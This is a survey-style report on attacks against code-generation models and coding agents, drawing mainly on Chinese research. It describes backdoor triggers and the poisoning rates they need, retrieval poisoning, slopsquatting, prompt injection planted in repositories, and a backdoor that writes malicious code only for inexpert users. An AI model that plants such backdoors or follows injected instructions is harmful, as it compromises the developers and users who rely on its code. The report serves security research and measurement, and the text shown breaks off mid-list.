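# Attacks on Code-Generation Models and Coding Agents in Chinese Academic Research

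## How code models and coding agents can be attacked

A code model is a neural network trained on source code to search, classify, summarise, complete or write code. A coding agent is a language model that reads a project, edits its files and runs commands to finish a software task. Both take in large amounts of text written by strangers, and an attacker who controls some of that text can influence the code they produce or the commands the agent runs. Research teams in mainland China and Hong Kong have studied such attacks for several years, at first mostly on models that search and classify code and more recently on agents.

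*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) divides coding tools into three generations. From about 2020, assistants such as the first GitHub Copilot completed lines as the programmer typed, and attackers could target them mainly through their training data. Chat assistants followed in 2022, and attackers could also use the text of the conversation. Since 2024, agents have had access to files, the command line and the web. GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's open-source projects, counted 110 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in September 2026 that began with an agent's draft, according to *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026). That was more than 40 percent of all pull requests, up from 17 percent in March.

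### One request, from training to the command line

Suppose a programmer at a small web shop asks an assistant to add a page where customers can upload photographs. An attacker's first opportunity to interfere came months earlier, while the assistant's model was being trained. Developers train code models on code from public repositories (project folders with their history of changes), and anyone with a GitHub account can publish one. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves in the way the attacker wants. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker controls.

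A poisoned model may misbehave for everyone, for instance by proposing an outdated cipher whenever a program needs encryption. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a review of 68 papers, lists variable names, words in comments and snippets of code among the possible triggers.

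Backdoors work because training favours whatever fits the examples. The attacker takes an ordinary example, an input *x* with its correct answer *y*, inserts the trigger to make *x\**, and swaps the answer for *y\**, the one the attacker wants. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the total error, which Chen and colleagues write as a sum:

total error = average error on clean pairs (*x*, *y*) + average error on poisoned pairs (*x\**, *y\**)

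A model can make both terms small at once by giving the correct answer when the trigger is absent and the attacker's answer when it is present. Tests on clean code measure only the first term, so a model with a backdoor can pass them. With the trigger present, the model would write a working upload page for the web shop but leave out the check on what kind of file a customer sends. The attacker then knows of a weakness in every program that contains such code.

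In data poisoning, the attacker controls only the training examples. An attacker who trains the model can also adjust the training process and then offer the finished model for download, which Chen and colleagues call model poisoning. Of the 16 papers on backdoor attacks in their review, 13 deal with data poisoning and four with model poisoning (one paper covers both).

Many assistants search a store of documentation, forum answers and existing code for passages that resemble the programmer's request, then add these to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented code generation. Anyone who writes public documentation or forum posts may be able to get material into the store, and in a company so can colleagues whose projects feed a shared index. As Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) explain in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey from Newcastle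 University, the planted material can simply be a plausible code example with a subtle security flaw, without any instruction to the model. The result is again vulnerable code, but only in answers to requests for which the search retrieves the planted document. Unlike a backdoor from training, which stays in the model, this attack ends when the document is deleted.

The new page will probably need a package, a bundle of ready-made code that a program can install and reuse, for instance to resize images. Packages come from public catalogues called registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where anyone with an account can publish under an unused name. An attacker can publish a harmful package and use a poisoned model or document to promote it. Models also recommend packages that do not exist, an error called package hallucination, and an attacker can register the invented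 name, which is called slopsquatting. Anyone who follows either recommendation installs the attacker's code. This is worse for the victim than a missing check, because a package can run code during installation, with all the permissions of the person installing it.

Up to this point a programmer could still have read the suggestion and rejected it. An agent acts on it. A host program assembles the agent's input from the user's request, source files, bug reports and error messages. The model proposes an action, the host program carries it out, and the result goes back into the input for the next round. Three other kinds of text often go in as well:

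- rule files, which tell an agent how to behave in a particular project;
- tool descriptions, which tell it what an external tool does and when to use it;
- skills, reusable folders of instructions, examples and scripts for a kind of task.

The model receives all of this as one stream of text and cannot reliably separate the user's instructions from other people's data. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by planting instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. In the web shop example, a planted instruction might lead the agent to send the database password to a stranger.

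Who can plant the instruction and whom it harms depend on where it is placed. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) contrasts two places on GitHub. A project's maintainers write its README, the introductory file, and visitors' agents read it, so an attack there harms the visitors. Anyone with an account can write an issue (a bug report or a request), and the maintainers' own agents read it, often with credentials to change the project. Whoever publishes a tool description or skill can plant an instruction in it. In repository poisoning, an attacker places malicious content in a repository that others will copy and work on.

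The damage an attack can do depends on what the agent may do without asking. Jha and colleagues distinguish six levels of autonomy, from L0, where the tool suggests the next words or lines and a person accepts each one, to L5, where the agent starts maintenance work on its own. They single out the moves to L3 and L4. At L3, the agent begins to run commands and install packages, so a planted instruction can affect the programmer's machine, although a person may still approve the risky steps. At L4, nobody approves individual steps, and people see only the finished result. The level depends on how a team uses a product, so the same agent may run at L2 on one team and at L4 on another.

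An attack can also pass through several of these stages. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of an injection that arrives in a poisoned document from the retrieval store and then triggers a tool that has more permissions than it needs.

### Comparing attack success rates

Experiments on these attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reaches the goal. Each study sets its own definitions of a trial and the goal, and these can affect the rate more than which agent is tested.

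In an invented case, one agent works on 100 coding tasks, each containing the same planted command. The agent has a 20 percent chance of starting that command in any single run, and three quarters of the commands it starts run to the end. If a person has to approve commands, they refuse two out of three planted ones. The agent runs some command, harmless or not, in 40 of the 100 tasks.

| How a study might count | Expected success rate |
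|---|---|
| One run per task, no approval, every started command counts | 20% |
| One run per task, no approval, only completed commands count | 15% |
| One run per task, a person approves commands, only completed commands count | 5% |
| One run per task, no approval, started commands as a share of the tasks in which the agent ran any command | 50% |
| Ten runs per task, no approval, a task counts if the agent starts the command at least once | 89% |

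The last figure is the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. For *p* = 0.2 and *K* = 10, this is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found comparisons like this in published work on jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a language model to comply with harmful requests. One paper reported a success rate of 89 percent for its own method and 31 percent for a rival. Its own method got 392 responses per request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising one, while the rival got a single response. A request that works one time in a hundred has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent the unaltered requests from another study to a small Llama 2 model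 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and reached a success rate of 83 percent without any jailbreak.

The judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, also introduces errors. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, exactly half of the attacks succeed on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. But the measured success rates are 60 and 46 percent, because the judge more often counts failed attacks as successes on the first system and more often misses successful attacks on the second.

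Studies of coding agents differ in the same ways. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, ran each of their AIShellJack tests once, let the editors run commands without approval, and counted a malicious command as a success even if it did not finish. *Trojan Horse* (2026) describes an automated method that repeatedly poisons a repository until an attack works. It produced at least one working attack in 132 of 136 repositories, or 97 percent. With four types of attack tried on each repository, 384 of the 544 combinations worked, or 71 percent. Because the method makes repeated attempts, neither percentage is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

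A success rate also doesn't show whether the agent noticed the attack. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) therefore reports an alert rate as well, the share of trials in which the agent flags the malicious content, warns the user or refuses. The two rates need not add up to 100 percent. An agent may never open the file with the planted instruction, and the attack then fails without an alert. It may also run the command and mention it afterwards.

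Two success rates are comparable only if the number of attempts, the agent's permissions, the definition of success and the reliability of the judge are at least roughly the same. Even figures from a single paper are not necessarily comparable, since the 89 and 31 percent rates were reported together in one paper.

### Which teams count as Chinese groups

A Chinese group is a research team led from, or with a substantial part based at, a university or institute in mainland China or Hong Kong. The definition depends on the researchers' institutions, so a team that works entirely in Singapore is not included, regardless of its members' nationality.

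A good deal of the research crosses borders. This report describes a team as mixed, and names its institutions, when it joins a mainland or Hong Kong institution to one elsewhere. Liu and colleagues include three authors at Singapore Management University, two at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, and one at Monash University in Australia. Chen and colleagues include seven authors at Nanjing University and three at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Both teams' work belongs in this report, but it should not be credited to China alone.

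### Kinds of evidence

Most poisoning research uses small models, partly because researchers have to retrain the model for every poisoning rate they test. Of the 16 backdoor papers in the review by Chen and colleagues, six attacked CodeBERT, which is tiny by present standards, and only two attacked GPT-3. Experiments on small models are good at isolating the effect of poisoning, because researchers can train the same model with and without the poison and keep everything else fixed. But they don't show whether a far larger commercial model would pick up the same backdoor after its developer has filtered the training data.

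To test commercial tools such as Cursor or GitHub Copilot, researchers plant instructions in a project, open it in the tool, and record which commands run. A success proves that the attack works on software people use, in the version and settings tested, though an update can change the result. Failures are harder to interpret because outsiders often cannot tell whether the model's training, a filter in the product, or chance stopped the attack.

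Measurement studies need no attacker. To study package hallucination, for instance, researchers give models many ordinary programming requests, collect the package names in the answers and look each one up in the registry. The frequency of names missing from the registry is an estimate of how many openings exist. Finding out whether anyone has used them requires observing live platforms.

Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that addresses AI agents and that the site does not display to human readers. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. The true number may be higher because the search could not detect attacks in visible text. It also could not determine whether the attacks had worked. When they replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them.

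## Poisoning experiments on models that search, classify and summarise code

Before language models could write whole programs, researchers trained smaller neural networks for narrower jobs: finding a function that fits a description, judging whether a piece of code has a defect or copies another piece, and describing in a sentence what a function does. Much of the early Chinese work on data poisoning concerns these models, and nearly all of it follows the same plan:

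1. Choose a target, meaning the inputs to attack and the answer the attacker wants for them.
2. Insert a trigger into a small share of the training examples and pair it with that answer.
3. Train one model on the altered data and another on the original data.
4. Compare the two models on clean test data, then insert the trigger into test inputs and count how often the poisoned model gives the attacker's answer.

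A backdoor works if the attack success rate is high and the score on clean data barely changes. The usual target is CodeBERT, a 125-million-parameter model from 2020. The exact percentages are mostly of historical interest because the model is so old and small, but the experiments show which triggers a model learns and why.

### Poisoned code search

A neural code search engine converts the query and every function in its collection into vectors (long lists of numbers) and ranks the functions by how close their vectors are to the query's. The model trains on functions paired with their descriptions and learns to place each function near its own description and away from the others. In *You See What I Want You to See*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used this training to link a search word to a trigger. Other researchers had already poisoned code completion models, but nobody had tried it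 on code search. Four of the paper's eight authors work at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, and the others work at two Australian universities (Newcastle and the University of Technology Sydney) and at Lehigh University in the United States.

The researchers used the Python part of CodeSearchNet, a public collection with 457,461 functions and their descriptions. The attack targeted queries containing the word "file". Its trigger was dead code, which has no effect on what a program does, in this case a loop that would write log messages but never runs. The researchers added this loop to the functions whose descriptions mention "file", about 6 percent of the training data, so the model learned to associate the word with the dead code. To exploit the backdoor, an attacker adds the same dead code to a flawed function, such as one that never closes the file it has opened.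 The function then ranks higher in searches containing "file". In one test query about deleting a file, a function that unsafely passes the file name to the operating system's command line moved from ninth place to first.

For the main test, Wan and colleagues took functions from about halfway down the list, inserted the trigger and recorded the new position:

average normalised rank = average over all queries of (position of the function with the trigger ÷ length of the list)

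A low percentage is good for the attacker. The measure of ordinary search quality is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 ÷ the position of the correct function. A perfect search engine scores 1.

| Model | Search quality, before and after poisoning | Rank of the function with the trigger, before and after | Share that reached the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (an older design) | 0.191, 0.164 | 50.4%, 4.4% | 73.0% |
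| Small transformer | 0.578, 0.577 | 48.9%, 7.9% | 5.2% |
| CodeBERT | 0.929, 0.918 | 43.8%, 29.1% | 0% |

The attack worked best on the recurrent network, which was the worst of the search engines. The network performed poorly even before the attack, and poisoning lowered its score by another 14 percent. The attack also required altering a large share of the "file" examples. With a quarter of them altered, only 0.3 percent of the functions reached the network's top five, and with three quarters altered, 11 percent did. The figure rose to 73 percent only when all of the examples, about 25,500 functions, carried the trigger.

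Wan and colleagues concluded that CodeBERT was fairly robust and credited its pre-training on a large body of code. Their own results for a second target word, "data", suggest otherwise, because the same trigger lifted functions to a rank of 13.8 percent on CodeBERT, about twice as high up the list as for "file".

### Poisoned defect and clone detectors

A backdoor in a defect detector lets an attacker get flawed code passed as sound. Li, Li and colleagues (2022) built a tool, CodePoisoner, to test this in *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*. They also attacked models for clone detection, which looks for copied code, and for code repair. All seven authors work in China, five at Peking University, one at Zhejiang University and one at Huawei.

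Earlier attacks on text models often inserted a nonsense word into a sentence at random. This fails in code because the result does not compile. Li and colleagues made 500 examples this way, and none compiled. CodePoisoner has four kinds of trigger that do compile. It can rename a method or variable, replace a number with an equal sum, insert a statement that does nothing useful, or insert a snippet that a small language model writes to fit the surrounding code.

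For defect detection, they defined success as follows:

attack success rate = functions that switch to "no defect" when the trigger is added ÷ functions that the poisoned model called defective without it

Li and colleagues altered 2 percent of the training data, or about 440 of 21,854 functions. When the trigger was a changed name, poisoning reduced CodeBERT's accuracy on clean code only from 63.1 to 62.8 percent. Adding that trigger to code the model had labelled "defective" changed the label in 99.8 percent of cases. Across all their triggers, tasks and models, the attack had an average success rate of 98.3 percent.

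The defect detector, however, was right only 63 percent of the time, and always guessing the more common answer in this data set would score about 54 percent. The model had learned few reliable signs of a defect, while the poisoned examples contained a perfectly reliable sign of "no defect". The attack's near-total success therefore doesn't show how well a backdoor would work in a model that analyses code accurately. The clone detectors are better evidence, since CodeBERT scored about 0.9 out of 1 there and the attacks still succeeded at least 96 percent of the time.

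The attack on CodeBERT's defect detector succeeded 98 percent of the time even when a language model wrote a different snippet for each poisoned example. The detector had no fixed string to memorise, so it had apparently learned the general style of machine-written snippets.

### BADCODE: triggers inside names

Dead code is easy to spot when used as a trigger, especially in a function of only a line or two, where the idle lines can outnumber the working ones. In *Backdooring Neural Code Search*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) present BADCODE, an attack that instead adds a short extension to a name the function already uses, as a programmer might change "add" to "add_num". This team is also mixed, with five authors at Nanjing University and two at Purdue University in the United States.

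BADCODE starts by counting the words in all the descriptions in the training data. It drops words like "the" and keeps the 20 most frequent, among them "file", "data" and "return". Frequent words will turn up in many future queries and give the attacker enough training examples to alter.

BADCODE then looks for a trigger to suit each target word. It takes fragments of names from functions whose descriptions contain the word, ranks them by frequency, and discards those that are also common in functions for other target words. Sun and colleagues showed why both steps matter by attacking CodeBERT with different fragments for the word "file", each time starting from functions about halfway down the list. Random fragments raised the functions only to 45 percent of the way down the list on average. Fragments such as "get", which are common in code about files but also everywhere else, left them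 at 49 percent. BADCODE's own fragments raised them to 21 percent. Random fragments have no existing link to files in the model, and "get" is linked to many kinds of request. A fragment found mainly in code about files is already linked to the word, so the poisoned examples only have to strengthen that link.

In the last step, BADCODE adds the fragment to a function or variable name in the chosen training examples. The victim then trains the model as usual. In the main experiments, the poisoned examples made up 5 to 12 percent of the data, depending on how common the target word was.

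In one example, Sun and colleagues use the query "return whether the given URI is valid" (a URI is an identifier such as a web address). CodeBERT's results include a function from OAuthLib, a Python library for logins. This function has a known flaw. Its pattern for recognising certain addresses is too loose, so a malicious address can bring down a web application that relies on it. They make "URI" the target word and put the trigger into this function.

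| Place in the results | CodeBERT trained on clean data | CodeBERT trained on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | another function | the flawed OAuthLib function |
| 2 to 12 | other functions | other functions |
| 13 | the flawed OAuthLib function | another function |

Before the attack, the flawed function would not have appeared on a page of ten results. Afterwards, it is the first suggestion, and it does roughly what the programmer asked for.

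The averages are less dramatic. The next table covers three target words and two models, CodeBERT and CodeT5. Sun and colleagues ran the dead-code attack themselves as a baseline, once with the same lines every time and once with varying lines. They also asked students to identify the poisoned functions. The last column gives the students' F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned functions they found with the share of functions they flagged that were actually poisoned (1 is perfect).

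| Attack | Average rank of the function with the trigger | Share that reached the top five | How well students spotted it (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | not given | not tested |
| Dead code, fixed | 27.7% | 0.03% | not tested |
| Dead code, varied | 31.4% | 0% | 0.87 and 0.98 |
| BADCODE, one fragment | 11.1% | 1.6% | 0.36 and 0.46 |
| BADCODE, five fragments in turn | 23.2% | 0% | 0.35 and 0.43 |

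In a list of 1,000 functions, a rank of 11 percent is place 110, where users are unlikely to look. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which the function starts in 11th place, just off the first page. BADCODE moved it into the top ten in 79 percent of cases and into the top five in 40 percent, compared with 65 and 21 percent for the older dead-code attack. This test is closer to how an attacker would work, but the function has to move up only one place to reach the top ten, and the older attack also does reasonably well.

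BADCODE's lead over dead code also depends on which team's dead-code figures one uses. For the word "data" on CodeBERT, Sun and colleagues measured a rank of 27.7 percent for the fixed dead-code trigger and 16.4 percent for BADCODE. Wan and colleagues had published 13.8 percent for the same kind of trigger, word, model and data set, which is better than BADCODE's 16.4 percent. Results on CodeBERT seem to vary a lot between training runs, and neither team reports how much.

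BADCODE's advantage in concealment is easier to believe. Six computer science undergraduates, in two groups of three, tried to identify poisoned functions. One group had seen examples of backdoors in image models, and the other had seen examples in text models. Each group judged 100 functions per attack, 25 of them poisoned, by majority vote. The group with the text examples found all 25 functions poisoned with dead code but only 10 of the 25 poisoned with a BADCODE fragment. Six students is a small sample, but the gap is large and appears in both groups.

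Qi, Yang and colleagues (2023), all five of whom work at the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, report far higher success rates for code search in *BadCS*: 91 to 100 percent on Python and 81 to 100 percent on Java. The four models attacked include CodeBERT. BadCS assumes a more powerful attacker, however, who also changes how the model learns, whereas BADCODE only plants examples in the data. BadCS first trains a clean model as a teacher. The infected model copies the teacher's scores for ordinary queries, but for queries with the attacker's keyword it learns to score code containing the trigger at least as high as the teacher's highest score. Copying the teacher preserves ordinary search quality, which even rose by about half a percent. BadCS also pairs some queries with unrelated code, so that the only link the model can learn is between the keyword and the trigger.

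BadCS is therefore a case of model poisoning, and its success rates are not comparable with BADCODE's. Still, the two attacks together are strong evidence against the idea that pre-training protects CodeBERT.

### Rewritten code as a trigger

Someone preparing a training set can remove triggers made of dead code or altered names without knowing which ones the attacker chose. Program analysis tools find and delete code that has no effect, and renaming every variable by a fixed scheme removes anything an attacker added to the names. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks for triggers that survive this cleaning. Five of the six authors work at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and one at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs.

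Most of their triggers are unusual ways of writing something the program needs anyway. For instance, a "for" loop can be rewritten as a "while" loop without changing what the program does. A cleaning tool cannot delete the loop without breaking the program.

The trigger has to be rare in ordinary code. If many clean examples contain the same pattern with correct answers, they contradict the poisoned ones, and the model does not learn to associate the pattern with the attacker's answer. When Ye and colleagues raised the share of clean examples containing the pattern to 60 percent, the attack success rate fell below half. How well a pattern works also depends on the task. One style of naming variables succeeded as a trigger 97 percent of the time in defect detection but 2 percent in clone detection. The best predictor of success was how quickly the model's error on the poisoned examples fell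 in the first few passes through the data. This fits the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut, which the model learns early because it is easier than the real task.

With 5 percent of the data poisoned, the rewrites succeeded in 93 to 99.7 percent of trials on CodeBERT across defect detection, clone detection, translation between programming languages and repair. The rewrites are hard to remove, but they need more poisoned data than older triggers to work as well. With 1 percent poisoned, their success rate in defect detection was 70 percent, compared with 99.8 percent for dead code.

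Standardising code style helps only if the defender happens to convert the trigger into a different form. Ye and colleagues used an unusual form of loop as the trigger, and the attack succeeded 89 percent of the time at a 5 percent poisoning rate. Converting all such loops in the training data to a different form cut the success rate to 7 percent. Standardising some other feature of style made no difference, and converting loops to the attacker's own form raised the rate to 99 percent. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to standardise every feature of style that might serve as one. Having a large language model rewrite the code is a more general remedy, but the ten models they tried destroyed only 48 to 77 percent of these triggers, compared with 78 to 100 percent of the older kinds. Automatic detectors, including spectral signatures, also caught fewer of these triggers.

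People find rewritten code only somewhat harder to spot than a fragment added to names, the method BADCODE uses. In a test of twenty people with computer science backgrounds, the group that knew about backdoors in text models had F1 scores of 0.92 for spotting dead code, 0.61 for name fragments and 0.48 for rewrites. The other group scored 0.84, 0.46 and 0.39. Most of the gain in concealment over dead code had already come with BADCODE. The main advantage of rewriting is that it defeats the automatic cleaning that would have stopped BADCODE.

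### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Settings unrelated to the trigger can determine whether an attack succeeds. In one of Ye and colleagues' experiments, which used three passes through the data, the fragment trigger succeeded in 4 percent of trials on clone detection. In their main comparison, which used the same model and poisoning rate (1 percent), it succeeded in 99.7 percent.

*Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) varied such settings one by one. The study comes from Singapore Management University and Tel Aviv University rather than a Chinese group, but it is a useful check on the Chinese results. Most earlier experiments had poisoned more than 1 percent of the data, and none on code models had gone below 0.1 percent. In a data set of 500,000 functions, 1 percent means 5,000 altered functions, which an attacker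 would struggle to get into popular repositories.

The attack targeted CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, three models that describe Java functions in a sentence. It was meant to make a poisoned model produce one particular harmless-sounding sentence for any function containing the trigger, whatever the function does. Such a backdoor could matter in code review, because some teams now read automatic summaries of proposed changes before accepting them.

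Twenty poisoned functions were enough to plant the backdoor in a training set of 454,451, a poisoning rate of 0.004 percent. With 20 in a set of 300,000, the attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters as well as their share, so the percentages in the Chinese studies are worth converting into numbers of functions.

| Experiment | Poisoned functions | Share of training data | Result |
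|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, search for "file", recurrent network | about 25,500 | 6.2% | average rank 4.4% |
| Sun and colleagues, search for "file", CodeBERT | about 25,500 | 6.2% | average rank 10.4% |
| Sun and colleagues, the same with less poison | about 6,600 | 1.6% | average rank 31.6% |
| Li and colleagues, defect detection, CodeBERT | about 440 | 2% | 99.8% success |
| Ye and colleagues, defect detection, CodeBERT | about 220 | 1% | 70% success |
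| Wang and colleagues, summaries | 20 | 0.007% | over 80% success |

An attacker can poison a code summariser with less than the roughly 1 percent of the data once thought necessary. That estimate has not been disproved for search, where even 6,600 poisoned functions had a modest effect. The difference is probably due to the task. A summariser only has to repeat a fixed sentence when it meets the trigger, which it can learn from a few examples. In a search engine, the function with the trigger has to rank above thousands of others, many of which fit the query better.

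Batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each parameter update, also made a large difference. With 0.05 percent of the data poisoned, a fixed line of dead code succeeded in over 30 percent of trials on CodeT5 when the batch size was 1, and never with larger batches. One likely reason is that a lone poisoned example determines the whole update, whereas in a large batch the clean examples outweigh it. Developers with little computing memory often have to use small batches, so they may be at greater risk. Wang and colleagues also found that triggers made of rare words or symbols work better and are set off by accident less often, which agrees with what Ye and colleagues found for rare styles.

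Larger models have not been immune so far. Ye and colleagues attacked a 3-billion-parameter version of StarCoder, which is 24 times the size of CodeBERT but still small for a language model. They poisoned 10 percent of the data, which is a large share, and their rewrites succeeded in 93 to 98 percent of trials.

Some newer work studies backdoors that can arise even when no attacker has tampered with the training data for the final task. In *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!*, the attacker poisons a pre-trained model that others download, so adapting it with clean data does not protect them. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) deals with natural backdoors, which are patterns that mislead a model even though nobody planted them.

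## Backdoor experiments on models that write code

A model that writes code can add a flaw to a program that had none, whereas a poisoned search engine can only reorder functions that already exist. A programmer usually has to accept the model's suggestion first, so the attacker needs the model to write flawed code that the programmer will accept.

Triggers are also harder to arrange for models that write code. In the experiments on defect detectors, researchers inserted the trigger into the test inputs, and BADCODE's attacker can publish the function that carries it. But an attacker who wants a stranger's editor to suggest bad code cannot insert the trigger there, so it has to be something that will turn up anyway, such as the surrounding code, the name of the project or the user's habits.

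### Poisoned completion and attacks on chosen users

This research began outside China. In *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020), four researchers at Tel Aviv University, Cornell and Columbia poisoned two models that suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. One was their own version of Pythia, a recurrent network that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor, and the other was a GPT-2 model with over 100 million parameters.

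The experiments targeted three security decisions that programmers make. The first is which mode to use for encryption. The outdated ECB mode encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks still look identical after encryption and an eavesdropper can see patterns. The other two are which protocol version protects a connection and how many rounds of computation turn a password into a key. In all three cases, the insecure option is valid code that runs normally. The insecure protocol version, SSLv3, differs by a single character from SSLv23, the name of the usual safe option.

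To prepare the attack, the researchers collected lines of code in which programmers choose between a secure and an insecure option, changed each choice to the insecure one, and inserted the lines into ordinary files (800 files in most experiments). This choice is the trigger, so every programmer who reaches that point gets the insecure suggestion.

Schuster and colleagues also designed a version of the attack that affects only chosen users. The attacker finds text that appears in most of the target's files and almost nowhere else, such as a copyright notice or the name of a module that the whole project imports. To make this text part of the trigger, the attacker adds it to the files with the insecure choice and prepares copies that omit the text and contain a secure choice.

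In three real projects, the targeted attack raised GPT-2's confidence in the insecure option from between 2 and 6 percent to at least 98 percent. The secure examples lowered its confidence in that option in other projects, from between 5 and 12 percent to below 1 percent, so an inspector who tested the model on unrelated code would find it slightly safer than before. However, the comparison with other projects used only four files for each type of decision. In a larger test aimed at one project, ECB became the top suggestion there in 73 percent of cases, up from none. The untargeted attack made ECB the top suggestion in 100 percent of cases across all projects.

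Those results come from model poisoning, in which the attacker might control an editor plugin or the server where a company trains its model. An attacker can carry out data poisoning with just a repository popular enough to be included in the training set. In 2020, a Python project with about 600 stars (GitHub users' marks of approval) ranked among the 5,000 most popular, and several websites sold stars.

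Schuster and colleagues extracted the identifying text from the same files they tested the attack on. A real attacker has to guess what a project's future files will look like. That guess is fairly safe for a module that nearly every file imports, but a project could change its file headers and unknowingly disable the trigger.

### A backdoor that depends on the user's skill

*A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger* (2024), from Beijing Jiaotong University, describes a backdoor that responds to signs of who the user is or how they work. The attacker spreads a compromised model that adds harmful code to its answers without breaking the requested program. How harmful the code is depends on how likely the user is to notice it.

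The paper presents this as a game in which an attacker uses the code model against a victim. The attacker chooses what the model will do for each kind of user, and the victim either reads the generated code or runs it unread. The attacker can gain permissions on the victim's computer, access to its data, disruption of its work and a lasting foothold, but being discovered puts these gains at risk.

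| User | What the model writes | Attacker's gain | Attacker's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs code without reading it | Code that does harm as soon as it runs | Immediate access or damage | Low, because nobody looks |
| Has some programming ability | A working program with a vulnerability | An opening for a later attack | Moderate, because the flaw could pass for a mistake |
| Expert | Good code | None for now, but the expert keeps using the model | Very low |

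Some invented numbers show why recognising the user is valuable. Suppose a successful attack is worth 10 points to the attacker and discovery costs 90, because people stop using the model. If *d* is the chance of discovery, then

expected payoff = 10 × (1 − *d*) − 90 × *d* = 10 − 100 × *d*

The attacker gains points on average only if *d*, the share of attacks a user notices, is below 10 percent. Attacking a beginner who notices 2 percent of attacks gains 8 points on average, and attacking an expert who notices half of them loses 40. If half the users are beginners and half are experts, the attacker loses an average of 16 points per user with a model that attacks everyone, but gains 4 with one that attacks only beginners.

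The paper gives a payoff formula but does not solve for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. This matters because an expert who distrusts a model could write requests the way a beginner does and inspect the answers. If enough experts did so, attackers could no longer safely target apparent beginners. The formula is therefore better read as an account of the attacker's incentives than as a prediction of what both sides will do.

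The experiments covered five models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and included triggers with varied wording, so the backdoor did not have to depend on one fixed phrase. The paper reports success, survival and exposure rates, but the researchers did not ask people to review the generated code. The attacker's whole calculation depends on the chance that a beginner or an expert would notice the malicious code, and that chance is still unknown. The model also doesn't run anything itself, so its most damaging option works only if the user runs the program without reading it.

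### Formatting style as a trigger

Outside China, a team in New Jersey, Qatar and Abu Dhabi later tested a developer's usual code formatting as the trigger and measured the flaws in the generated code (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026, *Poison with Style*). Many programmers use a tool that automatically changes their spacing and line breaks to match a standard style, and 68 percent of the popular Python projects the team examined require a particular style. The user then supplies the trigger in every file without doing anything unusual.

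They trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 32 billion parameters, to write vulnerable functions in files formatted by one such tool, Yapf, and secure functions elsewhere. To test it, they removed a function from real programs and asked the model to fill the gap. Some programs did tasks where the vulnerability could easily arise, and others were a random sample of 1,000. The table gives the share of completions with the vulnerability.

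| Vulnerability | Relevant programs, with and without trigger | Random programs, with and without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Missing checks on input | 90.9%, 5.8% | 46.8%, 1.4% |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 64.8%, 5.4% | 29.8%, 0% |
| Input that can run system commands | 80.9%, 3.6% | 30.8%, 0.4% |
| Input that can run scripts in a visitor's browser | 95.2%, 9.5% | 83.2%, 0.6% |
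| Input that can alter a database query | 35.3%, 1.1% | 1.0%, 0% |

The attack worked less well on random programs, probably because many functions offer no natural place for the flaw. Still, the gap between the columns is good evidence that a 32-billion-parameter model can learn a trigger as unobtrusive as the placement of line breaks. But many programmers share a formatting style, and it reveals little about their skill. The trigger would therefore suit an attacker targeting a company with a house style better than one trying to avoid experts.

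An attacker must control the model's training to plant the backdoor. Tran and colleagues used roughly 14,000 to 33,000 training examples for each vulnerability, half of them poisoned, so the realistic attacker is someone who publishes a finished model for download. The five poisoned models also became worse at ordinary programming. Their scores on two standard tests fell by an average of 6 and 7.6 percentage points, more than the drop of less than 5 percent reported in the abstract.

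Tran and colleagues counted a completion as vulnerable if CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of flaws, flagged it. A team that runs the same checks on its code would therefore get a warning for every successful attack in the table, but one that relies on reading the suggestions might miss the flaws.

### SABER and the written reasoning

Some small models write better code if they receive a plan first. In one arrangement, one model turns the programmer's request into a chain of thought, which is a series of steps in plain language, and a second model turns those steps into code. *SABER* (2024), from Nanjing University and the Changshu Institute of Technology, puts the backdoor in the model that writes the plan.

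The attack has four stages:

1. The attacker takes training examples that pair a request with a correct plan and changes an operator in the plan, so that a step might subtract where it should add.
2. CodeBERT, here used as a tool by the attacker, finds the word in the request that is most closely related to the operator.
3. The attacker marks this word in bold, which serves as the trigger.
4. The planning model trains on a mixture of altered and ordinary examples, and the attacker releases it for others to use.

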